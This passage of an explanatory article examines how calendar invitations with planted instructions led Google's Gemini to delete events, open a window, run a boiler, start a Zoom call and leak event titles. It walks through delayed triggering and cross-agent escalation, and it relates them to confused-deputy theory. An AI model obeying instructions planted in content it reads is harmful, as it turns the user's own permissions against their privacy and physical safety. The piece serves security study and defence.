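# How AI assistants that read a calendar can be made to operate devices: cross-service privilege escalation in agent frameworks

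## What happens when an AI assistant reads a calendar?

Cross-service escalation is a security problem in AI assistants that work with several services. It occurs when someone writes text that the assistant reads through one service, such as a calendar, and the text causes the assistant to act through another service that the writer has no right to use, such as a home-automation system. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated the problem on Google's assistant Gemini, with calendar invitations that led it to open a window and start a video call.

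### From question to answer

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions it can call, and letting it decide which ones to call and with what arguments. Google's *MCP Reference* (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside services) defines a tool as a capability for performing "an action in the real world". This definition covers both looking up a dentist's appointment and closing the blinds.

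Gemini consists of several agents in a hierarchy. The main model, called the orchestrator, is at the top. It interacts with the user, breaks each request into tasks and passes each task to a specialised agent for mail, calendar, files or the home. When Nassi and colleagues studied the system in early 2025, the orchestrator was a general-purpose model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, and the available agents and tools could differ between the web, iPhone and Android versions.

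Suppose the user asks, "what are my next events?" The orchestrator plans a single task and gives it to the calendar agent, which calls a tool that fetches events. Google publishes calendar tools for other companies' agents, and these give a fair idea of what such a call involves, though Gemini's internal tools may differ in detail. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes the fetching tool, list_events. By default, it covers the next seven days and returns up to 100 events at a time. Each event includes its title, description, location, organiser and a list of the people invited.

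The calendar agent then returns its output to the orchestrator. A model's context is all the text it is given when it produces its next output, whoever wrote that text. Each agent in Gemini has a private context, so the orchestrator receives only what the agent outputs. But that output has to include the event titles, because the user asked for them. The titles therefore enter the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator answers that the user has a dentist appointment at nine and a budget review at two.

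The titles also stay in the context for the rest of the session, because the assistant uses the conversation so far as its short-term memory. A title retrieved to answer one question is still there when the user types the next message, even if that message is only a thank-you.

### Who may give orders

When the orchestrator writes its answer, its context holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and the event titles. The user wrote some of those titles, but a receptionist at the dental practice may have written another, and a stranger yet another. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and nothing in the sequence reliably establishes which parts the model should follow as instructions.

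David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness of websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's entry, so that the database engine can never interpret the entry as a command. He sees no equivalent for language models, which only predict the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark outside text as data and train a model to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, but in his view these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

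Schneier (2025) goes further in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, writing that current systems "have no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data". Taken literally, that seems too strong, because in ordinary use an assistant reports an event's title rather than obeying it. But the model does not separate commands from data reliably enough to withstand every carefully worded attack.

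*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) first fully described the attack that exploits this gap, and named it indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no direct access to the assistant plants instructions in content that the assistant is likely to retrieve, and the model may then follow them as if the user had typed them. The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people had usually assumed that the attacker was the user, who is instead the victim in the indirect version.

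Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications they built. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because planted text could control whether and how the model called other functions. Their worked examples show that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. They also distinguished passive delivery, where a search retrieves the text from a web page, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it to somebody, for instance by email. A calendar invitation is also active delivery, because the sender chooses the recipient. Some researchers, including Nassi and colleagues, use the word "promptware" for prompts that an attacker has engineered to behave like malware.

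### What a wrong call could do

How much a planted instruction matters depends on the agent's privilege, meaning what its tools allow it to do. A tool is low-privilege if misusing it would do little harm and high-privilege if misusing it could do real damage. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* states that an agent using the calendar tools inherits the user's permissions. A tool call therefore runs with the user's rights even if someone else's text led to it. This can make the agent a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

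Google describes Gemini's connections to mail, calendars, messaging, home devices and the phone itself. Some of these work automatically until the user disconnects them, and Gemini uses an available app without the user having to name it. According to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, Gemini can find, create, reschedule and cancel events, but it cannot invite guests. On an Android phone, it can open apps and websites, take photos, reply to messages and switch the phone off, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*. The home devices Google lists include lights, outlets, heaters, thermostats, curtains, blinds and shutters.

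Nassi and his co-authors rank such actions by harm. They rate harm from negligible to critical, separately for money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and use the worst of the four as the overall rating. The table applies their ratings to things an assistant with these connections might do.

| Action | What a wrong call could lead to | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's events to the user | Nothing, taken by itself | Not rated |
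| Delete or add an event | A missed meeting, or a trip to one that does not exist | Minor |
| Switch on lights or a boiler | Wasted energy, perhaps for days if nobody is home | Moderate |
| Open a web link that gives away the user's location | An outsider learns the neighbourhood or town | Moderate |
| Send the user's events to an outsider | Loss of important private information | Severe |
| Open a window | A burglar gets in, or someone takes pictures of the user at home | Critical |
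| Start a video call or recording | An outsider watches or hears the user in real time | Critical |

The lower half of the ranking is debatable. Controlling a lamp ranks above deleting an appointment because the scale treats almost any effect on the user's surroundings as a moderate safety matter and a lost meeting as easy to restore. But missing a hospital appointment might matter more to the user than a change to a lamp. The user also can't always fully reverse a calendar change, since Google notes that Gemini cannot recall an email already sent to an event's guests. The upper half is harder to dispute, although opening a window on the tenth floor is a smaller problem than opening one at street level.

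Sources differ slightly on what Gemini can do with locks. Nassi and colleagues include them among the devices that Gemini's home agent can control. Google says in its current help page that Gemini cannot unlock a door or complete security actions that need a PIN, and that for unsupported actions it opens the Google Home app or links to it. When Gemini first gained home controls, Willison (2024), in *1st November 2024*, asked whether Google had considered prompt injection and concluded that it had, "at least a bit", quoting a notice that ruled out some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Google evidently considered some devices too sensitive to hand over, but Nassi and colleagues were able to open a motorised window, which a burglar could use as well as a door.

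The permission also grows as the user adds devices, because connecting Gemini to Google Home covers every current and future home and device in the account. Someone who connects them to control a few lamps, and adds motorised shutters the following year, has already given the assistant control of the shutters.

### Why reading is cheap to grant

Reading a calendar looks harmless compared with this list, and permission systems treat it that way. Google's setup steps for its calendar tools request only read-only permissions, although the same server also offers a tool that deletes events. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* labels list_events as read-only and non-destructive, but it does not label update_event as read-only, and that tool needs a permission that allows writing. Applications may use such labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and an application that did so would be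 unlikely to ask before retrieving next week's events.

Letting an assistant read a calendar without asking for approval is sensible if the concern is what a call will change. Users also want this, since an assistant that asked before every read would soon stop being useful. The main danger in reading data has traditionally been that the wrong person sees it, and here the user is reading their own calendar.

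When an agent reads a calendar, however, it also takes in text that other people wrote. People outside the account write many of the event titles and descriptions that list_events returns, and if the calendar accepts invitations from strangers, they too can put text into the model's input. Another of Google's labels for the tool doesn't reflect this. Google defines an "open world" tool as one that can interact with external entities, such as web search, and marks list_events as not open world. That is a reasonable description of where the request goes, since the tool consults the user's own calendar, but it doesn't account for who wrote the results.

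Google's setup guide advises users to avoid having an agent process events from unverified sources, because these may contain hidden instructions that can hijack the session. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because a user who asks what is on next week is asking because they haven't yet seen the events.

David C passes on a stricter rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's invitation could still report the title, but it would have no more right to operate the windows than the stranger has.

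### How an invitation gets onto the calendar

This matters mainly because Google Calendar can add an invitation when it arrives, before the recipient has done anything. The data that list_events returns marks an attendee who has not yet replied as "needsAction". Captain (2026), in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, points out that people value the convenience of having flights and bookings appear on their schedules automatically.

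Three settings govern what happens, which Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* gives under the heading "Add invitations to my calendar":

- "From everyone" adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address.
- "Only if the sender is known" adds an invitation automatically if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before. Other invitations arrive by email only.
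- "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds nothing until the user answers.

The middle option is the newest. Google introduced it in July 2022 to reduce spam (Google, *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*, 2022), well before anyone connected Gemini to a calendar. Administrators can choose the default for their organisation, and individuals can change it for themselves.

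It is hard to tell which setting most people have. Nassi and colleagues expect most users to keep the default, which is plausible, but the default seems to vary. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* describes a default that keeps a stranger's invitation off the calendar until the recipient confirms knowing the sender. Figueiredo, in a help article for the scheduling service Zeeg, says that the filter is on by default "for some users". Both articles explain how to switch to "From everyone" so that bookings appear without a further click. By contrast, The New School's *Manage Invitations in Google Calendar* advises the university's members against "From everyone" and recommends waiting for a response.

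Even the middle setting offers incomplete protection, because it filters by whether the user knows the sender, and some of the people with a motive to locate someone or get into their home are acquaintances, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Nassi and colleagues make this point, and add that users may be put off by Google's own warning that choosing this setting can reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts.

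The strictest setting keeps unanswered invitations off the calendar, but they still arrive by email. Gemini can read email too, and Nassi and colleagues list email subjects among the places where an attacker can plant instructions. A user who changes the calendar setting and then asks the assistant to go through the inbox may still bring the stranger's text into the assistant's context.

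## How did a calendar invitation open a window and start a video call?

Nassi and colleagues thought the industry underestimated what a stranger's text could make Gemini do once it was in the assistant's context. Earlier research on fooling machine-learning systems had often assumed an expert attacker with inside access to the model and a cluster of expensive processors, which made attacks on real products look impractical. Nassi and colleagues instead assumed an attacker without that expertise, access or hardware.

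### What the attacker needs

The attacker only needs to know the victim's email address and be able to send an invitation, an email or a shared file to it. The victim is a private individual who uses Gemini for everyday tasks such as reading mail, arranging meetings and controlling home appliances. Nassi and colleagues suggest several possible attackers, including a burglar who needs an open window, an obsessive fan who wants to watch a celebrity, and a marketer who wants to promote a product.

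Attacking a thousand people takes hardly more effort than attacking one, since the attacker only has to send the invitation to more addresses. The attacker can also vary the wording, so a filter that searches for one known text would miss the other versions.

In the demonstrations, nothing happens until the victim asks the assistant about events or email, and the victim usually has to send another message as well. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack, halfway between malware that needs a click and malware that needs none, because they say the average user checks meetings or emails several times a day. This seems to understate the victim's role a little. Someone who checks by opening the calendar app puts nothing into Gemini's context, and the researchers give no figures on how many people ask an assistant instead.

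Nassi, Cohen and Yair tested three assistants that Google offered to the public: the Gemini web application, the Gemini mobile application and Google Assistant, which by then also ran on Gemini. The mobile application included both the Android and iPhone versions, according to the study's website. They used only their own accounts, so the apartment, the phone and the deleted appointments were theirs.

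### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The study sorts its 14 scenarios into five classes, according to how far the effect gets from the text that caused it.

| Class | Scenarios | Where the effect occurs | Assistants listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech, spam, phishing | In the assistant's replies | Google Assistant, mobile |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | In the facts the assistant saves about the user | Web |
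| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding events | In the service that supplied the text | Web |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows, switching on a boiler, controlling lights | In a service run by another agent | Mobile |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file, locating the user, starting a video call, sending out event titles, sending out email subjects, spreading a worm | In an app on the user's phone | Mobile, Google Assistant |

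Short-term context poisoning is also the first step in all the other classes of attack. It lasts for one conversation, and by itself it can only change what the assistant tells the user. In one demonstration, the user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings and it read out abuse. In another, the user thanked the assistant and it recommended investing in a crowdfunding project, with a link.

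Nassi and colleagues write that they filmed all 14 threats, but by their own account three of the 14 are not new demonstrations. For phishing, they argue that the attacker could replace the crowdfunding link with a link to a fake login page, and that users would trust it more coming from Google's assistant than from an unknown email. They include disinformation for completeness and rely on someone else's earlier demonstration. The worm, a program that spreads itself, is an extrapolation: if planted text can send out the contents of a mailbox, an attacker could collect the contacts in it and email the same text to them. All three are plausible, but the study itself shows eleven scenarios. (The count isn't quite stable in the other direction either. In the abstract of their talk at the DEF CON security conference, Nassi and colleagues mention 15 exploits.)

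### Deleting an event

The calendar case is the simplest and a useful baseline for the others. The attacker schedules a meeting with the victim and puts an instruction in the meeting's title. When the victim asks Gemini to read out the week's events, the agent fetches them, and the title enters the context along with the rest. After the victim's next message, the agent deletes another event, which the attacker has not chosen. Nassi and colleagues also made the agent add events.

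The sender of an invitation has no right to delete the recipient's other appointments, so this is already an abuse of the assistant's authority. But it stays within one service. The same agent read the text and acted on it, and it misused a tool that Google had given it for calendar work. If Google had given the agent only the tool for reading events, the attack would have failed.

That remedy would do nothing for the window. The calendar agent never had a tool for opening windows.

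### Two safeguards already in the design

Gemini's developers had anticipated that a problem in one agent might spread to others, and they included two rules to prevent this. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly. Each agent's context was also private.

These rules are sensible because a mail agent taken over by a stranger's email still can't command the thermostat or see what the home agent is working on. As far as the study shows, neither rule failed during the attacks. The calendar agent never started the home agent, and no agent saw another's context.

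The calendar agent's output still has to include the event titles, which can contain a stranger's words. This output is the only channel the design leaves open, and it carries those words to the one component allowed to start other agents. The private context hides the calendar agent's intermediate work from the rest of the system, but the attacker doesn't need that work.

The calendar agent could keep planted sentences from getting through by returning only the times of events, or only their number, but a user who asks what is on next week wants to know what the meetings are about. Separating agents can limit which of them receives untrusted content directly, but it can't by itself make that content safe for the agent that receives the report.

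Nassi and colleagues are not entirely consistent about isolation. Their recommended defences include private contexts for agents and a rule that only the orchestrator may start other agents, and they credit isolation between contexts with helping to prevent both the home attacks and the app attacks. But they also describe both rules as already in force when their attacks succeeded, so isolation can't deserve much of the credit. The defences, which they assess as a package, may still work together because some of the other measures are new.

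They also suggest allowing no more than one agent call in a single run of the model. It isn't clear that this would have helped either, because each of the user's messages in the window case leads to only one call. The user's question leads to a call to the calendar agent, and the user's thanks lead to a call to the home agent.

### Why the text waits for a "thanks"

Each planted title in the study is worded so that the list of events appears to end and a new instruction from the user appears to begin. The text then describes an action and, in nearly every case, tells the assistant to wait for a certain kind of reply from the user before acting. For the window and the boiler, that reply was something short and polite, such as "thanks". In the deletion case, almost any word would trigger the action.

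This technique is known as delayed tool invocation, or delayed triggering, and it is older than the study. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found it in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Google then called Gemini. He describes it in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. He had noticed that when Bard analysed an image containing planted instructions, it would call the tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the tool that gave access to the user's own mail and documents. Google had evidently decided that the assistant should not open private data in the same turn in which it had taken in outside text. (A turn is one message from the user and the assistant's response to it.)

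The restriction ended with the turn, but the outside text stayed in the conversation. Rehberger sent an email containing a task for the assistant to carry out at the user's next request. When he asked about the email, the assistant retrieved it and did nothing unusual. He then asked something else, and it searched his files for a document about cats and brought the contents into the chat.

A year later, he tried the same approach on Gemini's long-term memory. Nassi and colleagues cite this earlier demonstration for their disinformation scenario. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, he uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary, which ends with an offer to tell him more. When he accepts, Gemini saves several false facts about the user, including that he is 102 years old. It then repeats that age in answer to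 a later question.

His explanation is that Gemini handles the delayed call as if the user had directly requested it. This fits with the context at the second turn, which contains a statement that a certain reply calls for a certain action, followed by that reply. The reply really does come from the user, so a safeguard that checks only who sent the latest message would miss the problem. It would also need to check where the earlier statement came from.

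The delay may therefore have served two purposes in the 2025 study. It let the planted text reach the orchestrator, which has to happen before another agent can start, and it kept the action out of the turn in which the text arrived. Nassi and colleagues emphasise the first purpose. They don't report what happened when an invitation title contained an instruction to act immediately, so it is hard to tell how much the delay contributed in each case. The deletion attack was also delayed, even though it needed only one agent, which suggests that crossing between agents was not the only reason for the delay.

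When Rehberger published the technique in 2024, he thought its consequences were limited for the time being, partly because Google had blocked one way the assistant could leak data. He warned in Embrace The Red that the impact would be high if Google added tools that could write or change things. By early 2025, Gemini had tools for the home and the phone.

### From the invitation to the window

The home attacks belong to the class that Nassi and colleagues call automatic agent invocation. One agent reads the planted text, and a different agent carries out the action. The window case goes as follows:

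1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with an instruction in its title, and it appears on the victim's calendar.
2. The user asks Gemini, in the mobile application, about upcoming meetings.
3. The orchestrator starts the calendar agent, which fetches the events.
4. The calendar agent returns its output, including the planted title, and the orchestrator answers the user.
5. The user thanks Gemini.
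6. The orchestrator starts the home agent and passes it a command to open the window.
7. The home agent calls its tool, and the window opens.

The attacks on the boiler and the lights followed the same steps, except that the sixth used a different command. All three attacks end in a physical action, meaning a tool call that changes or records the user's surroundings.

The mistake was in the orchestrator's decision at step six, when a polite reply led it to issue a command that the user had not given and that had nothing to do with the original question. It is hard to find a malfunction in the ordinary sense at any single step. The calendar agent reported the calendar accurately, and the home agent received a valid command from the only component entitled to give it one, on behalf of a user who was entitled to open the window.

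Through cross-service escalation, an attacker who had permission to put a line of text on a calendar was able to open a window. Nassi and colleagues describe this as escalating privileges beyond those of the agent that first read the text. The extra privileges all came from the user, who had connected the home devices to the same assistant that read the calendar.

### From the invitation to the camera

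The video call begins in the same way, with an invitation whose planted title reaches the orchestrator when the user asks about upcoming meetings. This time, the title contains a link to a Zoom meeting that the attacker controls. When the user says thanks, the orchestrator starts the utilities agent, which can open apps and websites on Android phones. The agent opens the link, Zoom launches and joins the meeting, and the attacker can watch the user through the phone's camera.

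The last part of the chain is new. Gemini only opens a link, which is a fairly minor action on most lists of dangerous things an assistant might do. Zoom then does the filming, using the camera permission it already holds for ordinary video calls. Nassi and colleagues call this class of attack automatic app invocation. They treat it as a further escalation because the attacker gains the permissions of an installed app in addition to those of Gemini's own agents. They also call it "on-device lateral movement", after the security term for an intruder moving from one compromised system to the next.

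This makes the app route harder to contain than the home route. Google decides what the home agent can do, and could in principle remove its most alarming tools. But a tool that opens links can reach any app on the phone that responds to them, and the result depends on the app and the permissions the phone's owner has granted it. The study doesn't include the phone's Zoom settings, so it doesn't show how many users' phones would join a call with the camera on without another tap.

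The researchers also started a video call without a calendar invitation, using instructions planted in an email's subject line. They list both the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant as targets for this scenario.

Several other attacks used a web browser instead of Zoom. When the utilities agent opened the attacker's URL, the attacker's server received the phone's IP address, which the researchers could use to estimate the phone's location. Opening a web page could also start a file download.

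Two invitations were also enough to extract private information through the browser. The first made Gemini include a web address in its answer, with the names of the day's events attached, and the second made it open that address after the user thanked it. The server at that address recorded the titles of six meetings. In a similar attack by email, it recorded the subject of a message in the victim's inbox. The calendar agent's private context didn't prevent the leak of event titles either, because the agent is supposed to report them. Its output carried the user's private appointments to the orchestrator along with the attacker's words, and the browser could then send the appointments anywhere.

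### Why only Android

The app attacks worked on the Gemini application for Android and on Google Assistant, but did not apply to the web version or the iPhone. Nassi and colleagues explain that this class of attack relies on the operating system's permissions to launch other applications. On Android, Gemini had a utilities agent that could use such permissions. In the abstract of their DEF CON talk, they add that Google Assistant "runs with OS permissions on Android devices".

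On an iPhone, a planted title could still enter the language model's context and affect what the assistant wrote, but the assistant had no comparable way to launch an app. The protection came from this missing ability, so it would presumably disappear if Google, or another company with its own assistant, added the ability on another system. The home attacks are different because they depend on the home agent and the devices connected to it, and don't require the phone to open another app.

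So the three kinds of case depend on quite different permissions:

| | Deleting an event | Opening a window | Starting a video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads the text | Calendar | Calendar | Calendar |
| Agent that acts | Calendar | Home | Utilities |
| Permission that causes the harm | To edit the calendar | To control home devices | Zoom's permission to use the camera |
| Who holds that permission | The agent that read the text | Another Gemini agent | An app outside Gemini |

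### What the demonstrations establish

In the demonstrations, the attacks worked against the assistants that Google's customers were using, with ordinary equipment and no access to the model's internals. This was worth showing because critics often dismiss attacks on machine-learning systems as working only against a laboratory copy.

Nassi and colleagues don't report how reliably the attacks worked. They describe no repeated trials and give no success rates, and they don't say how many wordings they tried before finding one that worked or how often the published wordings failed. A language model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so an invitation title that opened the window nineteen times out of twenty could produce the same short film as one that opened it once in twenty, even though the first would be much more worrying.

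The researchers also used their own accounts, so the person talking to Gemini in the films presumably knew what to ask and what to say afterwards. Real users might ask about something else, end the conversation once they had heard their schedule, or notice a strange title on the calendar or in the answer. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red that the victim may or may not notice the planted text. This doesn't make the attacks unrealistic, since many people thank an assistant without thinking about it, but the study didn't measure how often real users would trigger them.

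For the attack on the lights, the paper prints an instruction to open the window, which looks like a copying mistake. It also describes invitation titles as the trigger for the spam and the abusive speech, but its summary table lists a shared Google document as the source. These inconsistencies make it harder for an outsider to repeat every case exactly, but they don't cast much doubt on the main result, since the researchers gave Google the videos and Google responded with fixes.

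The results describe Gemini as it was in early 2025, and the paper doesn't specify which underlying model was running in each demonstration. It also states that the protections Google has since described were either ineffective or not yet in place during the tests. The study therefore can't show whether the same invitations would work on a later version. The structural problem is that an agent's report carries other people's words to a component that can act. This problem doesn't depend on a particular model, although how often a model follows those words might.

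### Disclosure

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google through its bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, until late May, to develop fixes, and met the researchers online on 6 March. On 26 June it asked them to include a statement in the paper. The public first heard about the attacks in August, when they were presented at two security conferences, Black Hat on 6 August and DEF CON on 10 August. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) covered the Black Hat presentation.

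In its statement, Google thanks the researchers and says that it had deployed several layers of defence to all users before the disclosure. It also calls the techniques and scenarios "theoretical", which is fair for the worm, but the researchers had filmed the window opening. In a fuller version of the statement, which Nassi and colleagues include as an appendix to the paper, Google credits them with helping it to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". The route from a calendar to a boiler was new, but Rehberger had already reported delayed triggering to Google in November 2023, and he reported its use against Gemini's memory in December 2024. According to Embrace The Red, Google judged the memory attack to be low in both likelihood and impact.

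Delayed triggering seems to have still worked after the 2025 fixes. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later published another attack on Gemini through phone notifications. Paganini reports in *Fake Context Alignment* that Google has since confirmed that updates to its classifiers blocked both the injection and the delayed triggering.

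## How does this differ from classic privilege escalation?

Nassi and colleagues call the step from reading the calendar to operating the window privilege escalation. The term comes from operating systems, where it means that a user or program gains rights the system was supposed to withhold. Engineers have dealt with that problem for about fifty years, and some of their experience may apply to an assistant that reads a calendar.

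### Unix and Android

On a shared Unix computer, each user has an account with limited rights, and an administrator account called root has almost unlimited ones. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of getting past these limits. In vertical escalation, an ordinary user exploits a bug in a program or in the kernel (the core of the operating system) to gain root's rights. In horizontal escalation, the user gains access to another ordinary user's resources, as when a student exploits a bug to read a classmate's essay. In both cases, the operating system has a rule against what the user does, but a mistake in the code lets the user get round it.

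On Android, permissions belong to apps, and Ji and colleagues again describe two forms of privilege escalation. In the first, an app without location permission can get the phone's location through the system settings app, which has that permission and so acts as a confused deputy. In the second, two apps can collude. One reads the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to the other, which has internet access and sends them out. Neither app exceeds its own permissions, but together they do something that neither could do alone.

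### Hardy's compiler

Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there.

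The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy could not blame any particular line of code. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became unsafe only when the company added the licence. He considers several checks and finds a problem with each. The compiler could block writes outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block writes to SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another.

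He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen logical operators.

Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. (The word has a much looser meaning when people discuss what an AI system can do.) In Hardy's version, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, so the attack fails.

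### The calendar case, point by point

Gemini's weakness developed much as the compiler's did. Reading out event titles became dangerous only once the assistant had tools for the home and the phone, though it still read them the same way as before.

The attackers' positions differ, however. Hardy's attacker ran the compiler himself and used an option intended for users, and the compiler treated the name he typed only as a file name. The sender of an invitation never uses the victim's assistant, and the orchestrator treats the meeting's name as an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse" and identifies it as the main mechanism behind indirect prompt injection.

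| | Unix kernel bug | Hardy's compiler | Colluding Android apps | Invitation that opens a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority | Root, or another user | The compiler, through its licence | Each app holds part of it | The user, who has lent it to the assistant |
| Boundary crossed | Between accounts | Between the user's files and the company's | Between two apps' permissions | Between content and instructions, then between services |
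| Code defect needed | Yes | No single faulty line | No | No single faulty line |
| Same result every time | Usually | Yes | Usually | No |
| What a patch can fix | The bug | How the program selects its authority | The channel between the apps | Particular wordings or routes |
| What a log would show | A process that gains rights it should not have | The compiler overwriting the billing file for a named user | Permitted actions by two apps | A permitted action after a message from the user |

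Collusion is the closest older case to the leak of event titles, which required both the calendar agent's access to appointments and the utilities agent's ability to open a web address. But developers of colluding apps intend them to work together against the user. Google built both of Gemini's agents to serve the user, and the attacker supplied only the text that connected them.

The uncertain outcome also makes fixes harder to verify. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) classifies the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic, and the outcomes of older attacks that inject database queries, scripts or operating-system commands as deterministic. Some attacks on operating systems do depend on timing, but an engineer who has fixed a kernel bug can run the old exploit again, and its failure is good evidence that the fix worked. If an old invitation no longer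 opens the window after an update, the update may have worked, or the model may have responded differently that time. A reworded invitation might also succeed where the old one fails.

Brodt and colleagues expect particular methods of overriding a model's safety training to stop working as companies update models and filters, but they expect the training to remain vulnerable to new methods. Google says it blocked delayed triggering by updating its classifiers, and this fix may be limited in the same way. Removing a tool is more dependable, because no wording can make an assistant use a tool it doesn't have, but the user loses the tool too.

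Logs would be less useful than in Hardy's case. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authority a "principal", and treat it as the unit of accountability. A log of principals' actions would have led Tymshare to the culprit, because he ran the compiler. In the window case, it would lead to the homeowner, whose account issued the command just after the homeowner had typed a message. An investigator would also need the text that was in the assistant's context at the time. The event data includes the organiser, so an investigator could probably recover the sender's address, but only if they already suspected the calendar.

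### Unauthorised, with every permission in order

In the window case, every permission was valid and every call well formed, but the user had not wanted the window open.

Saltzer and Schroeder call an event unauthorised if it happens against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and add that it may "possibly even" break the constraints the system is supposed to enforce. An event can therefore be a security violation, rather than just a misunderstanding between a user and a product, even if it breaks none of the system's rules. Their three categories of violation are the release of information, its modification and the denial of its use. Leaking event titles and deleting an appointment fit these directly. The window requires a small extension, from the information in a computer to the things a computer controls.

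It is hard to work out in advance who can do what. To find out whether a person called O'Hara could access a certain file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. With an assistant, one must also check whether he can write text that reaches a program with access. Google Home's settings would show that O'Hara has no access to the window, and the calendar's settings would show only that he can send an invitation, so neither would reveal that the invitation might open the window.

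### Actions the request does not need

Researchers have proposed at least three ways of fitting such cases into a definition, and the definitions disagree about what counts as privilege escalation.

Ji and colleagues have the broadest one. They model the work of an agent system as a sequence of states in which agents produce actions. An action is either a tool call, including its arguments, or a message from one agent to another. For a user's request *q*, they write $T_q$ for the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. Privilege escalation occurs if any agent, in any state, produces an action outside this set:

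$$\exists\, S_i,\; a \in \mathbb{A},\; \tau_a \in T_a \;:\; \tau_a \notin T_q$$

Here $S_i$ is a state, $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of agents, $T_a$ is the set of actions that agent *a* produces in that state, and $\tau_a$ is one of those actions.

When the user says thanks, no action is needed, so $T_q$ is empty. The orchestrator's message to the home agent and the home agent's tool call are both outside the set. By this definition, the window case includes two escalations, even though the home agent only followed the orchestrator's instructions. Deleting an appointment also counts, although that attack involves only the calendar. The definition is convenient because it doesn't require establishing who wrote the planted text or how it influenced the model.

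$T_q$ is hard to find. Ji and colleagues write that the set is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance", meaning that the definition assumes an ideal judge who knows the right answer. The set may also not be unique, since an assistant could find the time of a dental appointment in either the calendar or a confirmation email. In other cases, the right action depends on what the agent reads. If the user asks it to warm the house before the first guest arrives, the right time to switch on the boiler depends on the calendar. A rule that prevented calendar text from influencing the boiler would block this request as well as the attack.

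The definition works well for measuring attacks because a researcher who designs a test can list the necessary actions for each task. A product has to approximate that list while the user waits. Ji and colleagues' own defence relies on rules about how information flows between tools and agents, and doesn't try to work out which actions are necessary.

The formula is also both too broad and too narrow. Under it, an assistant that unnecessarily checks the weather before reading out the calendar has escalated its privileges. Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents go beyond the request only when an attacker causes them to, but real agents also do so by mistake.

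On the other hand, the formula doesn't seem to cover Hardy's original confused deputy. His attacker asked for debugging output in the billing file, which required the compiler to write to that file, so the action belongs to $T_q$. Ji and colleagues include malicious users among their attackers, so they presumably intend to cover this case, perhaps by leaving forbidden actions out of $T_q$. But the formula has no term for permissions. It compares what happened with what the user asked for, whereas an operating system compares it with what the user is allowed to do. An assistant that serves more than one person needs both comparisons.

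### Who gave the instruction?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, judge an action by its context and require four properties:

- Task alignment: the agent's work as a whole serves an objective the user has authorised.
- Action alignment: each individual action serves that objective.
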